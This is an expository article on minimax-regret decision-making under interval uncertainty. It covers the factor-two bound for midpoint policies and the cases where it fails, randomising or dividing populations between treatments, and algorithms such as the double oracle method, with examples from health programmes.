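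Planners may not have a prior they trust in any case. In *Robust Planning over Restless Groups*, Killian, Biswas and colleagues chose minimax regret for ARMMAN's programme because it does not require probabilities over the intervals. With so few calls, there is little data on how mothers respond to one, and even less for judging how likely each value in an interval is.

Plug-in policies can still work well in practice, because the true probabilities need not be the worst ones. Verma and colleagues report that in a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers, the plug-in policy reduced the cumulative drop in engagement by 32% compared with making no live calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

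The choice of plug-in values also matters. In the six-week trial, a policy based on predictions trained for accuracy reduced the drop by 10%. A policy based on the same type of model, trained instead to choose calls that would lead to more listening, reduced it by 31%. Both policies treated a single set of predicted probabilities as the truth. Neither study included a minimax-regret policy, so it is unknown whether one would have kept more mothers listening.

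## When regret is at most twice the minimum, and when it is not

Killian and colleagues write that the maximum regret of a reward-maximising policy can be "arbitrarily large" compared with that of a minimax-regret policy. This could refer to the difference between the two maximum regrets, their ratio, or how regret builds up over a longer programme. The two-arm proof shows that the difference can grow without limit, but the ratio in that proof never exceeds 2, which follows from a 2006 theorem.

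### Difference, ratio and horizon

In the original two-arm problem, the ratio is exactly 2 for a planner who always acts on the same arm. In the variant where arm B gives a reward of R − 1, the ratio for a planner who always acts on arm A is 2 − 1/R, which is 1.9 when R = 10 and 1.999 when R = 1,000.

In any single problem, the range of possible values limits how far a policy's maximum regret can exceed the minimum achievable, but not the ratio between them. If all values lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a regret above 1, but a maximum regret of 0.9 is 900 times the minimum if the best policy has a maximum regret of 0.001.

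A longer horizon raises the limit on the difference. Suppose a planner faces the original two-arm choice every week for H weeks and must use the same rule throughout, with both arms starting each week in the bad state. Always acting on A then has a maximum regret of HR, and the even split has HR/2. The difference, HR/2, grows in proportion to H, but the ratio is still 2.

Discounting limits this growth. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to about 6.5 over 10 steps and almost 10, the upper limit, over 100 steps. Killian and colleagues used this discount factor, and when they lengthened their simulations from 10 steps to 100, the regret of the policies they compared with their own rose, but at most roughly doubled.

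### The factor-two theorem

Adam Kasperski and Paweł Zieliński proved in 2006 that, in a wide class of problems, the midpoint policy's maximum regret is at most twice the lowest achievable. A typical problem is to find the quickest route through a road network when the planner knows only an interval for the travel time on each road. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2018) showed in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* that the factor of two also holds when the comparison includes randomised policies.

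The theorem has two conditions. Each parameter must be free to take any value in its interval, whatever values the others take. The value of every policy must also be linear in the parameters:

V(π, w) = x₀(π) + x₁(π)w₁ + x₂(π)w₂ + … + xₙ(π)wₙ

The coefficients x₀, x₁ and so on can depend on the policy but not on w. In the route problem, xᵢ is 1 if the route uses road i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the negative of road i's travel time. In an MDP where only the rewards are uncertain, xᵢ is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects reward i.

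Write m for the setting with every parameter at its midpoint, π_m for the midpoint policy, and MR(π) for the maximum regret of a policy π. The theorem states that MR(π_m) ≤ 2 × MR(π) for every π. Chassein and Goerigk (2014), in *A New Bound for the Midpoint Solution in Minmax Regret Optimization*, proved it by averaging over settings on opposite sides of the midpoint. In the terms used here, the argument has four steps:

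1. Let w be the setting where the midpoint policy has its largest regret, and let w′ = 2m − w be its mirror image. If w puts a parameter a quarter of the way up its interval, w′ puts it three-quarters of the way up. Every value in w′ is inside its interval, so nature could choose w′ too.
2. Suppose nature tosses a fair coin between w and w′. Because value is linear, the average value of any policy π over the two settings is V(π, m), its value at the midpoint. Its average regret is therefore ½[V*(w) + V*(w′)] − V(π, m).
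3. The first term is the same for every policy, and V(π, m) is largest for the midpoint policy. No policy therefore has a lower average regret over w and w′ than the midpoint policy.
4. The midpoint policy has a regret of MR(π_m) at w and at least zero at w′, so its average is at least half of MR(π_m). Every other policy has at least this average, and a policy's maximum regret can't be lower than its average.

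With reg(π, w) for the regret of π under w, the whole proof fits on one line:

MR(π) ≥ ½[reg(π, w) + reg(π, w′)] ≥ ½[reg(π_m, w) + reg(π_m, w′)] ≥ ½MR(π_m)

Randomised policies need no separate treatment. If a policy chooses among others with fixed probabilities, its value is a weighted average of theirs, and a weighted average of linear functions is linear.

The three calling schemes described earlier satisfy both conditions. The midpoint policy, X, has its largest regret, 30, at p = 0, whose mirror image is p = 1. X's average regret over these two settings is 15, so no scheme, and no random choice among them, can have a maximum regret below 15. Y has the lowest maximum regret of any single scheme, 22. Choosing X with probability 2/7 and Y with probability 5/7 lowers the maximum regret to 15.7. X's maximum regret is therefore 1.4 times the minimum without randomisation and 1.9 times the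 minimum with it.

So if some policy has zero regret under every setting, the midpoint policy does too. Kasperski and Zieliński note in a later survey, *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, that this gives a quick way to find such a policy when one exists.

### How close the midpoint policy comes to the limit

The ratio can reach 2 even without randomisation. Suppose a health worker must visit three families, one after another, and wants to minimise the sum of the times at which the visits end. Two visits take exactly one hour each. The other takes d hours, where d could be anything from 0 to 2.

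| Position of the uncertain visit | Sum at d = 0 | Sum at d = 1 | Sum at d = 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Last | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

At the midpoint all three orders are equally good, so a planner who uses the midpoint might put the uncertain visit first and have twice the minimum regret. If the maximum of d were 1.98, the midpoint would be 0.99, and the planner would put that visit first and have 1.96 times the minimum regret.

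Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Chassein and Goerigk write that the midpoint policy usually does much better than the guarantee, and that it is often the minimax-regret policy. Kasperski and Zieliński report that it performed well in computational tests. They describe a refinement that compares the midpoint policy with the best policy for the highest possible costs and keeps whichever has the lower maximum regret. This refinement does well except on rather artificial problems, but its worst-case ratio is still 2. These tests concerned networks with uncertain costs, so they are weak evidence about planning problems with uncertain transition probabilities.

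A planner can sometimes calculate a tighter guarantee for the problem at hand. Chassein and Goerigk search for the pair of mirror-image settings that gives the highest lower bound on regret, then divide the midpoint policy's maximum regret by that bound. The three calling schemes have only one mirror-image pair with p at the ends of its interval, so the bound is 15 and the guarantee stays at 2.

*A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2016) allows nature to mix any settings with any probabilities. In the calling example, nature's best mix is p = 1 with probability 0.476 and p = 0 otherwise. X and Y then both have an average regret of 15.7, which lowers the guarantee for X from 2 to 1.9.

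The theorem assumes that the planner can find the best policy for the midpoint. For some problems, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, this is too hard to do exactly in a reasonable time. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, then no fast method for these problems can guarantee regret within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Kasperski and Zieliński explain that when all the intervals have zero width, the minimum regret is zero, so such a method would have to find an exact optimum.

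*A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model* (2026) uses a weaker guarantee that Ganesh, Maggs and Panigrahi introduced. A solution meets it if its cost in every setting is at most α times the lowest possible cost in that setting plus β times the minimum regret. The minimax-regret solution satisfies this with α = β = 1. When the factor-two theorem applies, the midpoint solution satisfies it with α = 1 and β = 2.

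### Plugging in a value other than the midpoint

The factor of two depends on where the assumed value lies in its interval. Suppose a planner can choose a guaranteed reward of 1 or an uncertain reward that could be anything from 0 to 1,000. A cautious planner who assumes the lower end compares 1 with 0 and takes the guaranteed reward. That choice has a maximum regret of 999, while the uncertain reward has a maximum regret of 1. A planner who assumes the midpoint would compare 1 with 500 and take the uncertain reward.

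Conversely, if the certain reward were 999, an optimistic planner who plugged in 1,000 for the uncertain reward would choose the uncertain one, with a maximum regret of 999 instead of 1. In the cautious case, the plug-in policy is also the maximin-reward policy, so the ratio of a maximin-reward policy's maximum regret to the smallest achievable maximum regret has no fixed limit either.

The proof extends to values between the midpoint and the ends. Suppose every assumed value is at least a fraction λ of the interval's width away from both ends. Nature can then put probability λ on the plug-in policy's worst setting and the remaining probability on another setting, chosen so that the average equals the assumed values. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the plug-in policy has at most 1/λ times the minimum regret. The factor 1/λ is 2 at the midpoint, 4 for a value a quarter of the way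 up the interval, and 100 for a value 1% of the way up. At the ends, λ is zero and the proof gives no bound.

An ordinary estimate can fall at an end of the interval. If health workers call 40 mothers and none resume listening, the estimate is 0, while a one-sided 95% confidence limit allows a response rate of up to about 7%. If another group had a known response rate of 0.1%, a planner who plugs in 0 would always call that group instead. That choice could lose almost 7 responses per 100 calls, while calling the first group could lose only 0.1.

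The proof also needs the set of possible settings to include the mirror image of the worst setting. Separate intervals always meet this condition, and so do some sets in which parameters are linked. In *On a constant factor approximation for minmax regret problems* (2012), Conde showed how to extend the result to other problems by using a point of symmetry in place of the midpoint.

A finite list of K settings may have no such point. If the planner plugs in the average of the list, the worst setting has a weight of only 1/K, and the guarantee weakens from twice the minimum regret to K times the minimum. Mastin and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit. The planner must pick one of K items, and in each of K settings a different item costs 1 while the rest cost nothing. Every item has the same average cost, 1/K, so a planner using averages could pick any of them. Any single item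 has a maximum regret of 1, but choosing at random has a maximum regret of 1/K.

Typical cases again look better than the limit. In *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems*, Chassein and Goerigk (2016) tested routes through 1,000 random networks with 16 settings each. The route chosen by averaging did far better than the guarantee of at most 16 times the minimum, although they measured its highest cost and not its regret.

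### When the parameters multiply

The midpoint policy has no such guarantee when value is not linear. Suppose a planner can either take a sure reward of 2 or start a project that yields 1,024 if all ten steps succeed and nothing otherwise. The steps are independent, and each has its own unknown probability of success, anywhere from 0 to 1.

At the midpoint, every probability is 0.5 and the project is worth 1,024 × 0.5¹⁰ = 1, so the midpoint policy takes the reward of 2 instead. If every step were certain to succeed, its regret would be 1,024 − 2 = 1,022. Starting the project has a regret of at most 2, so the midpoint policy's maximum regret is 511 times as large.

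The proof breaks down at its second step because the project's value at the midpoint no longer equals its average value over a setting and its mirror image. The mirror image of ten certain successes is ten certain failures. The project's value averages 512 over these two settings but is only 1 at the midpoint.

Uncertain MDPs contain products like this whenever a reward lies several uncertain steps away, because the probability of reaching the end of a chain is the product of the probabilities along it. Engelen and colleagues use chains of uncertain choices in their proofs for this reason.

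Narrower intervals reduce the problem quickly:

| Interval for each step | Maximum regret of taking the 2 | Maximum regret of starting the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 4.19 | 1.89 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 55.67 | 2.00 |
| 0 to 1 | 1,022 | 2 |

The midpoint policy takes the 2 in every row. In the first row, this is also the better choice by minimax regret. In the second row, the policy's regret is 2.2 times the minimum, and with intervals 0.5 wide it is 28 times the minimum. Killian and colleagues used that width around most of their estimates for ARMMAN's programme.

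Dividing both rewards by 1,024 keeps all values between 0 and 1 and leaves the ratio at 511, so large rewards are not the cause. If there are n steps, the project pays 1 and the certain reward is 2/2ⁿ, the ratio is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. As n increases, this ratio grows without limit while the difference between the two maximum regrets stays below 1, which is the reverse of the two-arm proof.

The example is extreme because the project gives no reward until the last step. In a health programme, rewards arrive every week. Suppose a call to one mother would produce exactly one extra week of listening. A second mother, if called, would listen each week with probability p until she stopped for good. Over ten weeks she would listen for p + p² + … + p¹⁰ weeks on average. At the midpoint, p = 0.5, this is 0.999 weeks, so the midpoint policy calls the first mother.

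If p could be anything from 0 to 1, this choice would have a maximum regret of 9, compared with 1 for calling the second mother. Over H weeks the ratio would be H − 1, so the midpoint policy would get worse relative to the alternative as the programme got longer. If p lay between 0.25 and 0.75, the ratio would be 2.7 over ten weeks and would never exceed 3, however long the programme lasted.

The factor-two theorem can also apply when value is non-linear in the parameter. Engelen and colleagues describe a device with an unknown amount of slip, p, between 0 and 1. The planner picks a calibration c, and the device works with probability 1 − (p − c)². Every calibration's value contains the same −p² term, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another. The differences between policies are therefore linear in p, which is enough for the theorem. The midpoint policy and minimax regret both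 choose c = 0.5.

Repeated visits to the same uncertain step can also make a policy's regret largest inside a parameter's interval. In a linear problem, regret is always largest with the parameters at the ends of their intervals. Engelen and colleagues compare two policies that reach a goal with probability 1 − x on the first attempt. After a failure, one policy can return to the start and the other cannot. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a goal worth 2, the expected discounted reward is higher by x(1 − x)/(4 − x) for the policy that can try again. This difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but reaches 0.072 at about x = 0.54. A planner who checked only the two ends would wrongly conclude that the policy without a second attempt had no regret.

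### How a prior changes the ten-step example

An expected-reward planner needs a prior over the ten probabilities, and the result depends on how that prior links them. If the probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the project's expected value is 1,024 × 0.5¹⁰ = 1. The expected-reward policy is then the same as the midpoint policy, so its maximum regret is also 1,022.

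Now suppose all ten steps share a single unknown probability p, perhaps because the same team carries out every step. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average of p¹⁰ is 1/11 and the project is worth about 93, so the expected-reward policy starts it. Each step is as uncertain as before, but a high p now helps all ten steps at once.

Even weak links between steps can change the decision. If the steps came in five pairs, and both steps in a pair shared one unknown probability, the project would be worth 1,024 × (1/3)⁵, or about 4.2, which is still more than the certain reward of 2.

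These links do not change the midpoint or minimax-regret policies. The midpoint of every interval remains 0.5, so the midpoint policy always takes the 2. The worst settings are ten certain successes and ten certain failures. Both remain possible whether or not the steps share a probability, so the minimax-regret policy chooses the project in all three cases.

The midpoint policy's choice can be reasonable even though its maximum regret is large. Under the independent prior, the project is worth more than 2 in only about 10% of settings, and on average it earns half as much as the certain reward. A planner who trusted that prior would have good reason to take the certain reward of 2. If there is instead one shared probability p, the project is worth more than 2 whenever p is above 0.54, which happens with probability 46%.

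### When the planner can decide later

The guarantee can also fail if the planner can wait for more information. *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (Goerigk, Kasperski and Zieliński, 2020) studies problems in which the planner makes part of a decision now, at known prices, and completes it once the uncertain prices are known.

Their example is a journey with two possible routes. The planner can buy the first route now for a − ε, where ε is small, or later for a. The second route will cost between 0 and b, where b is much larger than 2a. With a = 100, ε = 1 and b = 1,000, the first route costs 99 now or 100 later, and the second will cost between 0 and 1,000.

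A midpoint planner assumes that the second route will cost 500, so the planner pays 99 now instead of waiting. If the second route turns out to be free, the planner has lost 99. A planner who waits can lose at most 1, by paying 100 for the first route if the second is too expensive. The ratio of these losses is 99, and in general it is (a − ε)/ε, which has no upper limit.

A planner who waits pays the second route's price or 100, whichever is lower, so the cost of waiting is not linear in the uncertain price. The cost is 0 when the price is 0 and 100 when the price is 1,000, for an average of 50, but it is 100 at the midpoint price of 500. The midpoint calculation leaves out the benefit of switching routes once the price is known.

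An expected-reward planner would include it. If every price from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, waiting costs 95 on average, less than the 99 for buying now, so this planner also waits. If the planner had to commit to one route today, whatever it turned out to cost, there would be no option to switch. Each choice would then have a linear cost, and the factor-two guarantee would apply again.

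## Randomised and divided choices

In the variant of the two-arm proof where arm B gives a reward of R − 1, the gap that Killian and colleagues found between the two criteria exists only because the planner can randomise. If the planner had to choose one arm, they would choose arm A under both criteria. Arm A has a maximum regret of R − 1, compared with R for arm B.

With more than two options, the criteria can lead to different choices even without randomising, as they did for the three calling schemes. Randomising between two of those schemes reduced the minimum regret further.

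### How much randomising can reduce regret

Mastin and colleagues prove that randomising can at most halve the minimax regret when value is linear and each parameter has its own interval. This follows from the factor-two theorem, because the midpoint policy is not randomised and its maximum regret is at most twice that of any randomised policy. The best non-randomised policy does at least as well as the midpoint policy, so the same bound applies to it.

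In their example, which reaches the limit, a planner must pick one of two items that could each cost anything from 0 to 1. Either item has a maximum regret of 1, because it might cost 1 while the other is free. Picking one at random with equal probability reduces the maximum expected regret to 1/2.

Adding more items of this kind makes randomising less useful. With ten items, the worst case is that one costs 0 and the other nine cost 1. A random pick misses the free item nine times out of ten, so its maximum expected regret is 0.9, compared with 1 for always choosing the same item.

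Randomising can help much more when the planner has a list of K possible settings. In the earlier K-item example, a random pick reduces the maximum regret from 1 to 1/K, which is 0.1 with ten items. The list allows only one item to be expensive at a time, whereas separate intervals allow nine of the ten to be expensive at once. Mastin and colleagues show that randomising can reduce the minimax regret by at most a factor of K.

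The number of options also limits how much randomising can reduce maximum regret, even when value is not linear. A random choice among n options gives at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more. That option's maximum regret is at most n times that of the random choice. With two options, randomising can therefore at most halve the lowest maximum regret achievable without it.

Randomising barely helps in the ten-step project. The best random choice, which starts the project with probability 99.8%, lowers the minimum regret only from 2 to 1.996. The midpoint policy's much larger regret comes from plugging in the midpoint, and a planner can avoid nearly all of it without randomising.

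### Treating part of a population

A planner who decides for many people can give different people different options. Suppose a health agency can offer a new treatment to any share of its patients. The existing treatment has a value of 0, and the new one's average effect could be anything from −2 to +6. If the agency gives the new treatment to a share δ, its regret per patient is 6(1 − δ) when the effect is +6, because it leaves out patients who would have gained, and 2δ when the effect is −2.

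| Share given the new treatment | Regret if the effect is −2 | Regret if the effect is +6 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The midpoint of the interval is +2, so the midpoint policy treats everyone and has a maximum regret of 2. Treating 6/8 of the patients lowers this to 1.5. For this interval, dividing the patients gives a lower maximum regret than treating everyone only if the agency treats more than two-thirds of them, so an even split is worse.

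No share can have a maximum regret below 1.5. If the effect were +6 with probability 1/4 and −2 otherwise, its average would be zero, and every share would have an expected regret of 1.5. A planner with this prior would have no reason to prefer one share to another. Under any prior with a nonzero mean, expected reward is highest when the agency treats everyone or no one.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general rule for two treatments, A and B. Let M(A) be the most by which A could beat B, and M(B) the most by which B could beat A. If a share δ receives B, the largest regret is δM(A) when A is better and (1 − δ)M(B) when B is better. As in the two-arm variant, the maximum is smallest when the two are equal:

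δM(A) = (1 − δ)M(B), which gives δ = M(B)/[M(A) + M(B)]

The maximum regret is then M(A)M(B)/[M(A) + M(B)]. If A has a known value W and B's value lies between L and U, the share receiving B is (U − W)/(U − L). If the two values are uncertain and each lie in their own interval, Manski gives the share as (U_B − L_A)/[(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

*Econometrics For Decision Making* uses the same result to measure what a planner loses when everyone must receive the same treatment. If M(A) and M(B) add up to 1, the maximum regret is δ(1 − δ) for a divided population and the smaller of δ and 1 − δ for a single treatment. Dividing the population therefore multiplies the maximum regret by the larger of the two shares, which is 0.75 in the agency's case and 0.5 when the treatments are evenly matched. If the larger share is 99%, dividing reduces the maximum regret by only 1%.

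The formula counts each unit of health equally. Manski also solves a case in which welfare is the logarithm of average health, so that losses weigh more than equal gains. If average health is 10 under the existing treatment and between 8 and 16 under the new one, the effect still lies between −2 and +6, but the share given the new treatment falls from 75% to 65%.

Dividing a population can also produce evidence. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes a school district whose students complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. With a new summer programme, the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula gives an enrolment share of (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%. A year later, 90% of the enrolled students have completed their first year of high school, which narrows the interval to between 0.9 and 3.9, and the district enrols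 40% of the next group. Later results raise the share to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100%, when the average is known to be 3.1.

A planner using the midpoint policy would compare 2 with 2.7 and enrol nobody, and so would never get the results that could correct the policy. This is partly because the planner considers only the coming year. A planner with a prior could also choose to enrol some students to learn from their results. Under Manski's rule, which he calls adaptive minimax regret, the planner chooses the share to enrol each year that minimises maximum regret for that year's students, and the learning is a by-product.

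### Dividing a group and tossing a coin

If a planner must treat everyone or no one and decides by chance, the formula for the share treated gives the probability of treating everyone. The greatest expected regret is 1.5 whether the planner divides the population or randomises, but the possible outcomes differ. Manski illustrates the value of dividing with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that will infect a whole community and kill everyone who goes without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving one treatment to half the community and the other to the rest saves exactly half. If the health agency tossed a coin and gave everyone the same treatment, the expected number of survivors would be the same, but either everyone would live or everyone would die.

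Manski thinks a reasonable agency could either give everyone the same treatment or divide people between treatments. The case for dividing is stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because the agency can learn from the first wave which treatment works and then save everyone in the second.

When there are many patients, randomising each patient's treatment separately works much like dividing the patients in fixed proportions. If the health agency had 1,000 patients and treated each with probability 0.75, it would treat between 723 and 777 of them about 95% of the time. Similarly, in the earlier example, the programme could make 1,000 calls to 2,000 mothers, of whom 1,000 would respond. A random selection would almost always reach between 450 and 550 of those 1,000, so the programme's actual loss would be close to its expected regret of 500.

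A clinician with a single patient can't divide patients among treatments. In a study of drug doses, Manski lets a public health planner give different doses to different patients but has the clinician choose one dose. The clinician could still choose at random, but the patient would receive only one dose.

### What nature knows about the draw

These results assume that the parameter values can depend on the planner's probabilities but not on the result of the draw. If they could also depend on the result, randomising would not help. An agency that treated everyone with probability 0.75 and no one otherwise would then have a maximum regret of 2 if it treated everyone and 6 if it treated no one, for an average of 3. Treating everyone outright would be better, with a maximum regret of 2.

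The assumption is reasonable when the true parameters already exist and do not depend on the draw. For example, a mother's reaction to a phone call does not depend on how the programme picked her name. Mastin and colleagues argue that in such cases the version without randomisation may be too conservative, because it treats costs as if an opponent set them after seeing the choice.

The planner does not need to keep the probabilities secret. Mastin and colleagues cite research on guarding valuable targets in which an attacker knows how likely guards are to be at each target, but not where they will be during the attack. The assumption fails if someone can react to the result of the draw. For example, if a hospital drew lots between two drugs and signed a long contract for the winner, its manufacturer might raise the price.

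Dividing a population relies on a similar assumption about who receives which treatment. If doctors gave the new treatment to the patients they expected to benefit least, the average effect among those patients could be worse than −2. Choosing patients at random prevents this, apart from chance differences between the groups.

### The objection about realised losses

One objection to tossing a coin is that it does not limit the planner's actual loss. If the health agency has to treat everyone or no one, treating everyone can lose at most 2. Tossing a coin reduces the greatest expected regret to 1.5 but raises the greatest possible loss to 6, because the agency may end up treating no one when the effect is +6.

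The agency would also have a reason to ignore the coin. If the coin landed on treating no one, the agency would have a policy with a maximum regret of 6. Applying minimax regret again, this time without randomising, would lead it to switch to a policy with a maximum regret of 2. Opocher makes a related point about research based on random samples, where a minimax-regret guarantee covers the method that produces a recommendation, not the particular recommendation.

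One reply is that the planner already accepts averages over chance. The value of a calling policy is an average over whether each mother answers, and a coin flip is another source of chance, with probabilities the planner knows exactly. This reply is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy a planner who chose minimax regret to guard against a large loss in a single irreversible decision.

The reply is more convincing when the planner makes many such decisions. Suppose an agency faces 100 unrelated choices like this one. Treating everyone each time could lose up to 200 in total. With a separate toss for each choice, the expected loss would be at most 150. Even if every effect were +6, the total loss would stay below 200 about 97% of the time.

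A planner could also limit which options the draw may select. Mastin and colleagues suggest minimising the greatest expected regret subject to a cap on maximum regret. For the three calling schemes, a cap of 30 would allow a draw between X and Y, with a greatest expected regret of 15.7, but would exclude S, which could lose 70. A cap of 22 would leave only Y. For the health agency, any cap below 6 rules out treating no one, leaving nothing to randomise.

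Another criterion gives large losses more weight. If the health agency squares its regret before averaging, the best coin treats everyone with probability 0.9. Its greatest average squared regret is 3.6, only 10% less than the 4 for treating everyone outright. Dividing the patients 75 to 25 gives a squared regret of 2.25, because the regret is 1.5 with certainty.

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) uses criteria of this kind to justify giving a treatment to part of a population. In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), where the planner also has sample data, the minimax rule for squared regret always divides the population, however narrow the range the data leave open. The share treated rises smoothly as the evidence for the treatment gets stronger. If a rule instead switched from treating no one to treating everyone at a threshold, an unlucky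 sample could lead to the wrong choice for the whole population. These results strengthen the case for dividing a population, but they don't remove the objection to tossing a coin for a single choice.

### Fairness and practical limits

Dividing patients means treating people differently when nothing known about them justifies it. Manski reports that the proposal is controversial for this reason, although nobody objects when investors diversify. He distinguishes between giving everyone the same chance of each treatment before the draw and giving everyone the same treatment after it. Dividing patients at random achieves only the first. A single coin toss for the whole population achieves both, but it brings back the risk of a much larger loss.

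Democracies usually require that similar people end up being treated the same, so people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But Manski lists exceptions in the United States, including random tax audits, jury service and the draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Randomised medical trials also give similar patients different treatments. They are considered ethical only when nobody can say which treatment is better, which is also the condition under which minimax regret divides a population between treatments.

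The fairness objection is weaker when a resource is scarce. ARMMAN can call only a small fraction of its mothers each week, so it can't treat them all alike. A lottery among mothers with similar intervals would at least give each an equal chance of a call, whereas a plug-in policy could repeatedly favour one mother over another because of a small difference in uncertain estimates.

Fixed costs can also make a division unattractive. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that when the better policy is unknown, minimax regret always divides the population unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections that don't depend on consequences. Suppose that if the health agency gives anyone the new treatment, it must pay a fixed cost of 1 for every patient in the population, treated or not. The best share falls from 75% to 62.5%, with a maximum regret of 2.25. If the fixed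 cost is 3, any division has a maximum regret of at least 3.75, while keeping everyone on the existing treatment has a maximum regret of 3, so the agency does better not to divide.

Some policies affect everyone even if the planner applies them to only part of the population. In Manski's example, a government could set different carbon emission rules for different companies, but all their emissions would affect the same climate, so no group would experience only the results of its own rule. The simple formula also assumes that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome. A vaccine that reduces transmission violates this assumption because the benefit of vaccinating one person depends on how many others are vaccinated.

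## Computing a minimax-regret policy

The examples so far have few enough policies to compare by hand, but planning problems usually have far too many. The smallest drone-navigation problem that Engelen and colleagues tested has 98 states and 7⁹⁵ deterministic policies, or about 2 × 10⁸⁰. A program therefore needs a quick way to compute the maximum regret of any one policy, and a way to search for better policies without listing them all.

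### Finding the worst setting for one policy

A policy's regret in a linear problem is always largest with every parameter at an end of its interval. This is because the benchmark V*(w) is the highest of several linear functions, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. Regret is V*(w) minus the policy's own value, which is linear, so the graph of regret never bends downwards either and has its highest point at an end.

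With 20 parameters, this still leaves more than a million combinations of endpoints. In many problems, though, the planner chooses a set of items, such as the roads on a route, and their costs add up. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a well-known rule to find the worst combination directly. It sets every chosen item to its highest cost and every other item to its lowest. If the cost of a chosen item rises by 1, the planner's total rises by 1 and the best alternative's total rises by at most 1, so regret cannot fall. If the cost of an unchosen item falls, only the alternatives can benefit.

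In their example, the planner must buy two of these five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest cost | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the planner buys items 2 and 3, the worst case is that they cost 5 and 2 while items 1, 4 and 5 cost 3, 3 and 0. The planner pays 7, but items 3 and 5 would have cost 2 in total, so the maximum regret is 5. Repeating this for all ten pairs shows that the pair with the lowest maximum regret is items 3 and 4, with a regret of 4.

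Mastin and colleagues found a similar rule for randomised choices. Each item gets an adjusted cost, equal to its lowest cost plus the width of its interval times the probability of buying it. The pair with the lowest total adjusted cost is the alternative that causes the most regret. This maximum regret occurs when the items in that pair have their lowest costs and all the others have their highest.

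Suppose the planner tosses a coin between buying items 3 and 4 and buying items 3 and 5. The adjusted costs of items 1 to 5 are 3, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the alternative is the cheapest pair, items 2 and 3. In the worst case, items 2 and 3 cost 1 each and item 5 costs 6. The planner then pays either 4 or 7, an average of 5.5, while the alternative costs 2. The maximum regret is therefore 3.5, which is lower than that of any single pair.

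Uncertain transition probabilities make the worst setting harder to find. Engelen and colleagues prove that, if the uncertain probabilities are independent, the difference in value between two policies is still largest with each probability at an end of its interval, provided that neither policy can return to an uncertain step that both use. The difference is then linear in each probability while the others stay fixed, so each in turn can move to one of its ends without reducing the difference. However, which end is worse for one probability can depend on the values of the others, so there is no simple rule for finding the worst combination.

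If a policy can return to an uncertain step, the worst setting may lie inside the interval, as in the earlier example from Engelen and colleagues where only one of two policies can try again after a failure. The exact point follows from the two values. Write V₁ for the policy that can step back to the start and V₂ for the other. With a failure probability of x, a goal worth 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, they are:

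V₁ = ½[x × ½V₁ + (1 − x) × 2], which gives V₁ = (1 − x)/(1 − x/4)

V₂ = ½ × (1 − x) × 2 = 1 − x

Subtracting one from the other gives

V₁ − V₂ = x(1 − x)/(4 − x)

The slope of this difference is zero when x² − 8x + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.536, where the difference is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072. The option to try again is worth nothing at x = 0, because the first attempt always succeeds, or at x = 1, because every attempt fails.

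A program could search a grid of values instead. Checking x at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would find a difference of 0.071, which is close enough for most purposes. But with 20 uncertain probabilities, a grid with five values for each would have about 95 trillion points.

### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed the double oracle method in 2003 for planning against an opponent who controls the costs. Applied to minimax regret, it treats the choice as a game between the planner, who picks a policy, and nature, which picks a parameter setting. An oracle is a procedure that finds one side's best reply to the other side's strategy. The method has four steps:

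1. Start with a short list of policies for the planner and a short list of parameter settings for nature.
2. Solve the small game between the two lists. The solution gives a probability to each policy and each setting, so that neither side could do better by changing only its own probabilities.
3. Find the planner's best reply to nature's probabilities among all policies, and nature's best reply to the planner's probabilities among all settings.
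4. Add these replies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither reply improves on the solution of the small game.

In the example of the three calling schemes, the planner starts with only scheme X, and nature starts with p = 0, its best reply to X.

| Round | Schemes listed | Values of p listed | Planner's strategy | Nature's strategy | Planner's best reply and its regret | Nature's best reply and the regret it causes |
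|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | X | p = 0 | S, 0 | p = 0, 30 |
| 2 | X, S | 0 | S | p = 0 | S, 0 | p = 1, 70 |
| 3 | X, S | 0, 1 | X with probability 0.7, otherwise S | p = 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | Y, 13.6 | p = 0 or 1, 21 |
| 4 | X, S, Y | 0, 1 | X with probability 2/7, otherwise Y | p = 1 with probability 10/21, otherwise 0 | X or Y, 15.7 | p = 0 or 1, 15.7 |

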